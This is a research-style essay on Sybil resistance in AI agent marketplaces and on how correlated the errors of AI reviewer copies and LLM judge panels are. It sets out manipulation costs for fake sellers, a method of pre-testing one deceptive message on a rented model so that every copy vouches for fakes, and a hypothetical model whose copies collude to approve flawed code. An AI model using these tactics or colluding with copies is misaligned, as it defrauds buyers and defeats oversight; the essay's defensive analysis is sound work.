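Anduin starts with the sellers that a buyer has already paid. It looks for other customers of those sellers, and then for new sellers that these customers have paid. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. Two other customers of that service have also used a new proofreading service. One paid $8 to each service, and the other paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to score the proofreader:

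- The maximum-flow score is 4, because all the trust has to pass through the buyer's own $4 payment.
- The summed score is 5. It applies the $4 limit to each customer separately, so the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1.
- The amplified score is 8. It multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who connect the two services, and lets those customers share the resulting capacity of 8 in any proportion.

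To give N a positive score, Mallory's accounts have to pay sellers that the buyer already uses, and she can't get that money back by moving it between her own accounts. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under all three methods, N's score can't exceed the total her accounts have paid those sellers. Adding more accounts doesn't raise this limit. The maximum-flow score also can't exceed what the buyer has spent.

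Ramji and colleagues tested the scores on 813 buyers who tried a new seller within 30 days. For comparison, they used collaborative filtering, which counts how many customers of the buyer's known sellers have also paid the new one. They checked how often each method, using the previous 90 days of payments, had ranked the new seller first. They also calculated the cheapest way to get a fake seller to the top of all 813 rankings.

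| Method | Buyers whose next new seller ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Share of the buyers' total spending | Cost of a place in the top 25 for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

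The amplified score was almost as accurate as collaborative filtering but about 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Maximum flow predicted poorly because it often gave several sellers the same score.

These costs are still low in absolute terms. Reaching first place under the amplified score costs about $10 per buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but reaching the top of that buyer's ranking would cost only $291. Mallory also receives the services her accounts pay for, so the attack costs her less if she can use or resell them.

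The proof assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fake seller. If Mallory does a few jobs properly, or tricks a few buyers into paying once, those buyers' payments can raise N's score without costing her anything. In Ruderman's terms, those buyers are confused nodes, and the theorem doesn't limit how much they add to the score.

Anduin also scores each seller separately, which makes it a scalar metric. Once Mallory's accounts have paid the buyer's known sellers, they can pay N, N2 and so on up to N2000, all of which can get the same score. Each additional fake costs only transaction fees. If a buyer stops using N after a bad job, N2 can take its place.

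The test measured whom buyers paid next, which doesn't necessarily show who did good work. A buyer with no past payments gets no scores, and a new seller gets none until another customer has tried it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers could start with a list of approved sellers, which would be a seed chosen by the market.

### A limit on the money at risk

A buyer may care less about a seller's exact rank than about how much money fraudulent sellers could take. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits that amount directly. Each agent extends a set amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment can go through only if paths of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity to cover it.

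The software reserves this capacity until the buyer reports on the result. After a good report, it releases the capacity and adds direct trust from the buyer to the seller equal to the payment. After a bad report, it permanently removes the reserved capacity. If the buyer hasn't reported by a deadline, it releases the capacity without adding trust.

Suppose honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to Mallory's accounts. The max-flow argument from Advogato then gives the limit:

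money at risk ≤ total trust from honest agents to the attacker's agents.

The money at risk includes payments awaiting a report and any others that could go through at that moment. Mallory's sellers all compete for the same $20, so 2,000 of them can't take more than one could. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under a rule that added up everyone's ratings, the amount grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The theorem predicts this result, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

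The system needs a starting set of honest agents, called TrustRoots. A new seller can buy trust from one of them for a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust. If Mallory wants honest buyers to risk $20 on her new accounts, she has to pay $20 first, and splitting the money among more accounts doesn't help. But she can also earn trust by working. If she does $100 of good work and the buyers report it, they extend another $100 of trust to her, which she can exploit later.

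The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest buyers report before the deadline, but a buyer may not discover a fault until weeks later. By then the software will have released the capacity, and Mallory can take the same $20 again. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice faults, but it also ties up capacity that honest sellers could use.

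Mallory can also do harm as a buyer by giving honest sellers bad reports. This destroys trust along the whole path, including trust between honest agents. If paths are limited to *H* links, she can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents for every dollar she has paid them. With a limit of six links, she could destroy up to $50 of trust after paying $10. The payments may not be a loss, since she may have received useful work or a refund.

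Stricter limits on the number and length of paths make the system refuse more honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph of 1,055 agents from about six months of Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of up to roughly $12 each. For 44% of the payments, no combination of paths in the graph carried enough trust. Half the payments succeeded when the system allowed up to eight paths of ten links each, but only 13% succeeded when it allowed a single path of two links.

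In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, every payment succeeded at the more generous setting. The method may therefore suit an established market better than a new one, where few agents have dealt with each other. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a $12 purchase but 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent.

### Combining popularity with competence

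Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC, which adapts PageRank to agents that hire one another. One random walk follows how often agents hire each other, and a second gives more weight to jobs that were successful, fast, cheap and safe. If *x* is an agent's score from the first walk and *y* is its score from the second, the combined score is proportional to

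*x*ᵖ × *y*¹⁻ᵖ,

where *p* sets the balance between use and competence. An agent that is popular but incompetent scores poorly.

The theorem about Sybil attacks guarantees little protection. Colluding agents can hold up to α + (1 − α)*v* of the usage score, where α is the probability that a walk continues at each step and *v* is the share of walks that start among those agents. At the usual α of 0.85, this limit is more than 85% even for a tiny group.

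A second part of the theorem covers the combined score, but it only guarantees that the group's share stays below 100%. Suppose ten of 1,010 agents collude and together hold 1% of the competence score, and the ranking weighs both scores equally. The formula then caps their share of the combined score at 88%. Their actual share would be much smaller if honest agents rarely hired them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

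This part also assumes that hiring one another doesn't improve the group's competence score. But the hiring agent reports how the work went, so M1 can report that M2 did a perfect job. To discourage this, Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose checking 1% to 5% of the reported relationships in each period and giving less weight to agents with unverified identities.

In Krishanamachari and Rajesh's simulations, the ranking resisted Sybil-style manipulation. But if walks can start at any registered agent, each new fake increases the share of walks that start within its group. They allow the operator to start more walks at verified agents instead, but this requires somebody to verify those agents.

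### One credential per person

Making identities scarce would help all these systems. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined this option in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the country's industry department. The report recommends two measures. Proof of personhood would give each person at most one root credential. Every agent would then carry a visible link to its principal, the person who answers for it.

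Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers many identities to improve its own reputation. Any genuine warnings about it get lost among the fake reviews. If each identity were linked to a verified principal, the reputation system could detect that all the endorsements came from one source and disregard them.

On the programmers' forum, the five approvals for N would then count as Mallory approving herself. A market could count a principal's endorsement of somebody else's agent only once, however many accounts repeat it. If the 20 busy reviewers on BSC belonged to one principal, their 21,863 ratings would count as at most 312, one for each agent they rated. The rule would also cover an agent that creates fake identities without its principal's knowledge, provided the new accounts carry the same link.

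In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described the identity and reputation systems available for open markets as largely immature. Companies can issue credentials to agents on their own platforms, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Many agents therefore have no verifiable identity, and no one has the authority to require one. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Most of those agents were not necessarily part of an attack, since one person may have good reasons to run several, but the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people running them.

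Payment companies already provide part of such a link. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. The card issuer knows who the cardholder is, but one person can hold several cards, so Agent Pay doesn't limit each person to one credential.

The usual checks that someone is a new person rely on government documents, phone numbers or credit cards. Reid and colleagues note that these checks are hard to extend to many people. Some are also weak, since people already sell phone verifications for fake accounts. A market could refuse agents without a strong credential, but it would then depend on the credential's issuer, much as Douceur predicted.

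Displaying the name of each agent's principal also creates a privacy problem, because anybody can connect that person's purchases and reviews, and a public blockchain keeps the record permanently. A market only needs a way to tell whether two endorsements come from the same person, so a credential could show a different pseudonym in each market. Mallory would then count once in each market, but if several markets combined their ratings, her pseudonyms would look like different people and she would count several times.

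Strict checks can also exclude honest people. Someone without official documents, a phone or a bank account might be unable to get a credential, leaving their agents with little or no influence. Looser checks would admit more people but also more duplicates. A large company may run a hundred agents that deal with different suppliers, and counting all their reviews as one discards useful information. If each company counts as a separate principal, Mallory can register several companies and be counted several times, unless the issuer checks who owns them.

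A person can also sell or lend a credential. The credential shows that somebody passed a check, but not who controls the agent now. If Mallory can pay 100 people $20 each to register an agent for her, she gets 100 apparently independent reviewers for $2,000. Some people would be less willing to lend a credential if somebody could actually hold them responsible for what their agents do. A market that uses credentials would still need a trust metric to limit the influence of people who have sold theirs.

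Ramji and colleagues point out that a credential also gives no information about the quality of a principal's agents. Two agents that answer to different honest people may still be copies of the same model and make the same mistakes.

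## What do the bounds say when the vouchers are copies of one AI?

Suppose the forum's founder asks an AI model to write the software that stores members' passwords. The founder can't check the code because it is too long, so asks 100 more instances of the same model whether it is safe, and all 100 approve it. These instances are copies because they run the same trained weights, even if their names and instructions differ.

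The copies' approvals may all reflect one judgement, which is the same defect as in Mallory's five endorsements of her own account. The copies are not Sybils, though, because the founder knows what they are and nobody passes them off as separate parties. A system that issues one credential per person would not detect the defect if 100 different people had each supplied a copy.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proposes a definition that covers this case. A new report is an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports somebody already has. In symbols, *I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0, where Θ is the fact in question, *R* is the earlier reports, *Z* is the new one, and *I* measures how much *Z* reveals about Θ to someone who already knows *R*. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded, so an honest copy can be an epistemic Sybil, and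 a report from one of Mallory's fake accounts may not be one if it adds new information about Θ.

Levien and Ruderman wrote about websites whose members were people. To apply their bounds to copies of an AI, we have to decide which kind of node a copy is, and that depends on what is wrong with the model.

### An untrustworthy model

If the model is disposed to help flawed code pass, all its copies are bad nodes. They may support one another without communicating, because identical weights tend to produce the same response to the same situation.

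The bounds work well against copies of one AI. In the small forum, the founder has a capacity of ten and anyone one step away has a capacity of five. If the founder vouches for one copy, which vouches for 99 others, the first copy receives at most five units of trust, keeps one and passes on four, so the forum accepts at most five copies. The limit would be the same with 10,000 copies, and their endorsements of one another don't raise it. If the founder vouches for several copies directly, the total is at most nine, because the founder keeps one of the ten units.

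PageRank gives a similar result. If the founder is the seed and vouches for A, B and one copy, 85% of walks continue past the founder and a third of those go to the copy. As long as no other honest member vouches for a copy, all the copies together can hold at most about 28% of the total score. Both metrics have the bottleneck property, so the founder's endorsement carries about the same trust however many copies there are.

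However, limiting the number of bad reviewers helps only if there are also honest ones. Five bad copies can't outvote 45 honest reviewers, but if the founder consults only copies, all five accepted reviewers are bad, and the founder gets five worthless approvals instead of 100.

Even an honest majority may not be enough. Levien noticed this problem in his design for a public key lookup service, in which 10 to 20 servers answer each query and the majority decides. His metric could guarantee that most of the accepted servers were good, but not that most of the servers responsible for a particular name were. He thought an attacker could probably capture a single name easily. Similarly, if three reviewers check each program and reviewers choose their own assignments, three of the five bad copies can assign themselves to the password software and approve it.

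### An honest model that an attacker can fool

Now suppose the model is honest but gullible. Each copy becomes a confused node once it endorses one of Mallory's accounts. If Mallory finds a message that persuades one copy to vouch for a fake, the same message may well persuade the other 99, creating 100 attack edges.

Suppose the copies are Advogato members five steps from the seed, each with a capacity of four. The bound is the sum of each confused node's capacity minus one:

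- With one fooled copy, at most 4 − 1 = 3 fakes can get in.
- With 100 fooled copies, at most 100 × (4 − 1) = 300 fakes can get in.

Each fake's capacity is limited too, so to get anywhere near 300, Mallory has to present different fakes to different copies. But she can send the same message from every account.

The theorem still holds, but the number of confused nodes no longer measures how much effort the attack took. In *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman suggests that an attacker's gain should grow at most in proportion to the effort the attack takes. He also points out that any proof of this needs an assumption about how much effort it takes to fool each node.

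With people, it is natural to assume that fooling 100 of them costs about 100 times as much as fooling one. If each person requires a separate deception that costs $300 to prepare, the 300 fakes cost Mallory $30,000, or $100 each. If one $300 deception works on all 100 copies of an AI, the fakes cost $1 each, plus the small cost of sending the messages. Both of Levien's measures of an attack, endorsements obtained and nodes attacked, are still at least 100 in that case, although Mallory prepared only one deception.

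Other bounds weaken in the same way. In SybilLimit's simulation, about ten fakes got in per attack edge. At that rate, 100 fooled copies would let in about 1,000 fakes. In Zhang and colleagues' payment system, the limit on losses rises from $20 to $2,000 if one message persuades 100 copies to extend $20 of trust each. A rule that requires ten separate chains of endorsements gives little protection if all ten pass through copies that believe the same lie.

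If a message has a 20% chance of fooling each recipient, it creates an average of 20 attack edges among 100 recipients, whether they are people or copies of one AI. But with copies, Mallory can search for a message that fools nearly all of them. If the model is publicly available, she can rent an instance and try thousands of messages in private before she approaches the forum. With human members, she would have to test her messages on the members themselves, who could warn each other. The copies' uniformity also helps the defenders, because a developer who learns of the message can correct every copy at once.

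### How much are 100 approvals worth?

Shared mistakes reduce the value of the copies' approvals even when nobody is attacking. Suppose *n* vouchers each estimate the same quantity, such as how many serious flaws the code contains. Their errors all have variance *v*, and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* independent vouchers it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of vouchers:

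*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 100 copies with a correlation of *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more copies barely increases it, because it can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | 10 vouchers | 100 vouchers | 1,000 vouchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
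| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble one another. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the same general point about expert estimates, that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

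The correlation has to be between the vouchers' errors, not their answers. Two excellent reviewers agree most of the time because both are right, and this doesn't make either redundant. The formula also assumes that all the vouchers are equally accurate. Bara proves that it measures their combined information exactly if, in addition, the errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation. If the correlations differ, the formula still works for a plain average, with *r* as the average correlation, but giving more weight to the more independent vouchers could be more accurate.

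Approvals are usually votes of yes or no, and for these the formula doesn't give the chance that the majority is right. Suppose each of 100 copies is wrong on 20% of questions and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. This can happen in at least two ways:

- On half the questions, all the copies give the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time. On the other half, they make independent mistakes. The majority is then wrong on about 10% of all questions.
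- A third of the questions are hard, and each copy has a 60% chance of getting a hard one wrong. The copies never make mistakes on the others. The majority is then wrong on nearly a third of all questions, which is worse than a single copy.

An effective number of two indicates that the copies' agreement proves little, but it doesn't mean that they vote as well as two independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, therefore combines the formula with a separate simulation of how often a majority of independent AI judges would be right.

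The founder can't tell from the approvals alone how correlated the vouchers are. In an example of Bara's, a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and a reporter who is right 70% of the time confirms it, which makes it 70% likely to be true. If a second, equally accurate and independent reporter agrees, the probability rises to about 84%. If the second report is an exact copy of the first, it stays at 70%. The two reports look the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by about seven percentage points in each.

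### Counting all the copies as one node

A natural remedy is to treat all copies of a model as one node with one capacity. On Advogato, the 100 copies five steps from the seed would then share a capacity of four. A message that fooled all of them could let in three fakes instead of 300. A rule that counts separate chains of endorsements would count ten chains through ten copies as one. The number of confused nodes would again be a rough measure of how many deceptions Mallory needs.

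The merged node could also bring in only three honest newcomers. This is a serious restriction if the 100 copies work for 100 different members who each know someone worth recommending.

Merging can also let a single mistake do more damage, because Advogato's capacities depend on distance. Suppose one copy is next to the seed and has a capacity of 200, while the other 99 are five steps away. The merged node is also next to the seed, so its capacity is 200. If Mallory fools any one of the distant copies, she can use the merged node's endorsements to let in up to 199 fakes instead of three. To prevent this, the operator would have to set the merged node's capacity separately instead of taking it from the closest copy.

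*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a similar remedy for markets in training data. Suppose two providers' datasets are valuable only together. The Shapley value, a standard rule that pays participants according to their average contribution, gives each provider half the money. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and all three parts are necessary, each account gets a third, so that provider gets two-thirds.

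Burnat and Davidson group data that appears to have the same origin and pay each group as one participant. They prove that a provider gains nothing from extra accounts if the manipulation leaves the groups unchanged and splitting doesn't raise the provider's share within its group. When the evidence of origin is imperfect, the possible gain depends partly on how much data is left out of its proper group. In tests with duplicated and nearly duplicated data, the attacker received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping. The proof concerns payments for data, so it doesn't transfer directly to trust metrics, but merging copies of one AI depends on the same kind of evidence of origin.

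### Which models count as copies?

Instances with identical weights clearly belong together, whatever their prompts. Fine-tuned versions, which a developer makes by training an existing model further, are harder to decide about. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares two models' weights. In a test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, the method gave very strong evidence of common descent for all 69 related pairs.

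That method counts two models as independent if each began training from its own random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's answers. This makes sense for tracing where a model came from, but for vouching it may miss the models that share mistakes. For example, a developer could train a successor from new random weights, but on much of the same data and on text the old model generated. The method would count the two as independent, although a message that fools one might also fool the other.

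A forum usually can't inspect a commercial model's weights, but *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers to a varied set of prompts. The test checks whether a suspected descendant matches its parent more often than unrelated models do. No fixed percentage of matching answers proves descent, because further training changes some models much more than others.

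A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that the text doesn't appear to contain. In experiments on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to love cats produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes came to prefer cats too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same model, but can also happen between different models if the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, so other training methods may not produce it. Even without this effect, a model that learns from another's answers can learn its mistakes.

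For a trust metric, it matters whether the same deception works on both models. The operator can test this by taking messages that fooled one model and sending them to the other. Until then, it seems safer to count all models with a known common origin as one. Counting two independent models as one wastes a useful opinion, but counting two that share a weakness separately lets Mallory use the same message twice. The forum would still have to rely on developers to disclose each model's origin. Bara points out that if independent sources get more influence, participants have a reason to hide that they are related.

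A graded rule avoids choosing a single threshold for what counts as a copy. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops one for news feeds, where AI can produce thousands of variations of the same post and no threshold reliably separates copies from independent posts. The method tries every threshold up to a chosen maximum. At each one, it groups the items that are close to exactly the same set of items and gives every group equal weight. It then averages the results across thresholds.

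Suppose the rule is applied to 100 versions of one model, all 0.01 apart from each other, and one unrelated reviewer more than 1 away from all of them, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 1% of the thresholds, the rule counts all 101 reviewers separately, and for the other 99% it counts the versions as one. Together, the versions get 50.5% of the weight, compared with 99% if each had its own vote. If they were 0.5 apart, they would get about 75%. Adding more near-copies makes almost no difference, but Mallory gains weight if she can make her versions look less alike.

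The rule therefore needs a measure of distance that reflects shared mistakes, and similarity of wording is a poor one. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations. In sets of four reports, changing only the style of the explanations changed the estimated number of sources by an average of 1.4, while changing the actual number of sources from one to four changed the estimate by only 0.04.

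*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests basing an agent's identity on a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator, or a deposit. Only the fingerprint would reveal that two operators use the same model. No current standard guarantees that a system counts AI voters as distinct entities.

### Do different prompts, tools and evidence help?

Counting 100 copies as one voucher can be too strict if they have different instructions, tools and sources. If these differences reduce the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.5 to 0.2, the effective number of vouchers rises from about 2 to 4.8. But at a correlation of 0.2 the effective number can't exceed five, so another thousand copies would add almost nothing.

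Giving the copies different evidence can make the margin of error on their combined estimate much more reliable. Bara had a small language model read invented company memos and work out each company's total revenue. Each memo was based on a slightly inaccurate figure. Bara then combined 16 readings into one estimate, with a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time if the readings were independent. The range contained it only 40% of the time when all 16 readings came from the same memo, partly because repeated readings shared many of the same mistakes, and 93% of the time when they came from 16 separate memos.

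This favourable result depends on the kind of mistake. The memos' inaccuracies were independent by design, and the model mainly made arithmetic errors that varied between memos. If a model consistently missed one type of security flaw, every copy would still miss it even if each were given a different program to study.

Tools help if their results don't depend on the model's opinion. If a copy runs the password software and breaks into it, the founder can verify the break-in. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the copy chose which attacks to try, and other copies might leave out the same ones.

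Changing the prompt usually makes less difference. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions had almost no effect on how independent the AI judges were. Giving each copy a different job may still help the copies find more flaws between them. For example, one could look for weak encryption while another checks who can read the files. But each part of the code has still had only one reviewer.

Using a measured correlation to set a trust metric's capacities is also risky, because the correlation describes ordinary mistakes, whereas Mallory looks for a message that fools every copy. If ordinary errors have a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies count as about nine independent reviewers for finding accidental flaws, though they may count as only one against an attacker who has found such a message. The operator can use the larger number when combining honest opinions, but should keep the single shared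 capacity when limiting an attack.

### Admitted reviewers can still be wrong

Even if the forum merges all the copies and Mallory fools none of them, the founder doesn't know whether the password software is safe. A good node in Ruderman's sense can sincerely approve dangerous code. This doesn't violate the bound, which limits only how many of the attacker's accounts get in, not whether what accepted members say about anything else is true.

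More endorsements can't fill this gap if they all depend on the same information. Bara applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result from information theory. It implies that reports derived only from one source can't together contain more information about the truth than the source does. Further readings can bring out details that the first one missed, but only up to that limit. A model may also add something it learned in training, which counts as a second source. But if the founder gives the copies only a description of the software, and the description contains the false statement that the software encrypts every password, 10,000 readings won't reveal the unencrypted ones.

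## How independent are the judgements of AI models in practice?

The founder's 100 copies counted as about two independent reviewers because the example assumed a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. Researchers have measured such correlations, mostly by giving many models the same test questions. The correlation is about 0.7 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model, and averages about 0.2 to 0.8 between different models, depending on the models and the task.

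### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered wrongly. In the first set, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the second set, with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

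When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if both were accurate models, even if they had different developers and designs. Having the same developer raised this rate by about seven percentage points in the first set and two in the second. One pair in the second set, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A forum that grouped models by developer would have counted these two as independent, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

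Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for each model's general habits, such as favouring the first option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same option on ten of them (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance. That sample is small, but a larger study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), also found more agreement than chance. It tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was.

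Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models fail together. Comparing the meaning of the models' ordinary writing barely helped. Compressing two models' texts together worked better, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when combined. On a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore removed only about half of the excess over chance.

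### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

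Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models gave only slightly more similar answers to harder questions, so question difficulty did not explain the trend.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found correlated errors among AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small models with public weights were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

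A shared developer made little difference to the correlation between the strongest judges. It averaged 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between strong and small models was much lower, at 0.07.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the rise with accuracy. If the key is wrong and three good judges are right, the researchers record three identical errors, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors as the judges improve. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, all four models gave the same answer to one question, but the key listed a different answer. Mistakes in the key don't seem to be the main cause, at least for small models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models'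 average shared error by only about 5%.

### Asking one model many times

That study asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. In the main test, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.91, any number of repeated answers is worth at most 1.1 independent ones. Each model tended to miss a given question in the same direction every time, so averaging its answers removed the random variation but left that consistent error.

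Repeated votes from one model are not independent either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model as a judge of other models' answers. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. A judge this weak would gain little from voting even if its votes were independent, but the correlation between repeated votes was also very high, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. For MiniMax judges it was 0.66 to 0.71, which still means that any number of votes is worth at most about 1.5 independent votes.

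A calculation that included the measured correlation predicted the accuracy of these repeated votes to within two percentage points.

### Panels of different models

Panels of different models do better, but usually by less than the number of models suggests. The table applies the formula for effective vouchers to several panels, although the result is only a rough guide for votes.

| Panel | Task | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
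|---|---|---|---|
| 15 answers from one small model | Estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 15 small models, one answer each | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Nine models from seven families | Judging how two sentences relate | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Picking the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small models with two prompts each | Picking the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
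| Six strong models and five small ones | Picking the better answer | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The forecasting figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which covers 568 questions. For comparison, it cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The difference is only approximate because the figures come from different studies.

Kohli tested whether a panel of nine models could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If the models had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

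Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The test deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are matters of interpretation. By the same formula, human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 on this task. Their judgements were much more independent than the models', though not fully independent.

Adding more models to the panel brought little benefit. The first five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, the next four added only 0.22, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

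On two other sets of questions, Kohli's best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The same happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best model on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

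A founder who wants to use the best judge needs some questions with known answers to identify it. A more independent panel doesn't always make better decisions. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three strong judges had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel of 11 had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time, because its small models made more mistakes. On a set of safety questions, where the strong judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

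None of these comparisons gives a mixed panel and repeated answers from one model the same budget. With 15 answers each, the mixed panel does better on numerical estimates, but the result could be different if one strong model costs as much as several weak ones.

Agreement between models can still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among four different models can identify correct scientific reasoning better than models trained specifically to grade it. The four models' unanimous answer was marked wrong against the answer key in only six cases, and two of those were grading mistakes. The others came from shared conventions, such as giving an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.

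### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Shared mistakes become more serious when a model reviews its own work or a copy's. The evidence is mixed on whether models recognise their own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more, but Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition with different prompts. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at naming which of them had written a text.

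A judge may also choose its own answer because the answer is better, or because it can't tell which is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, controlling for this, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer, and checked whether the judge was still as likely to choose it. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's.

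The remainder was large for some models. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

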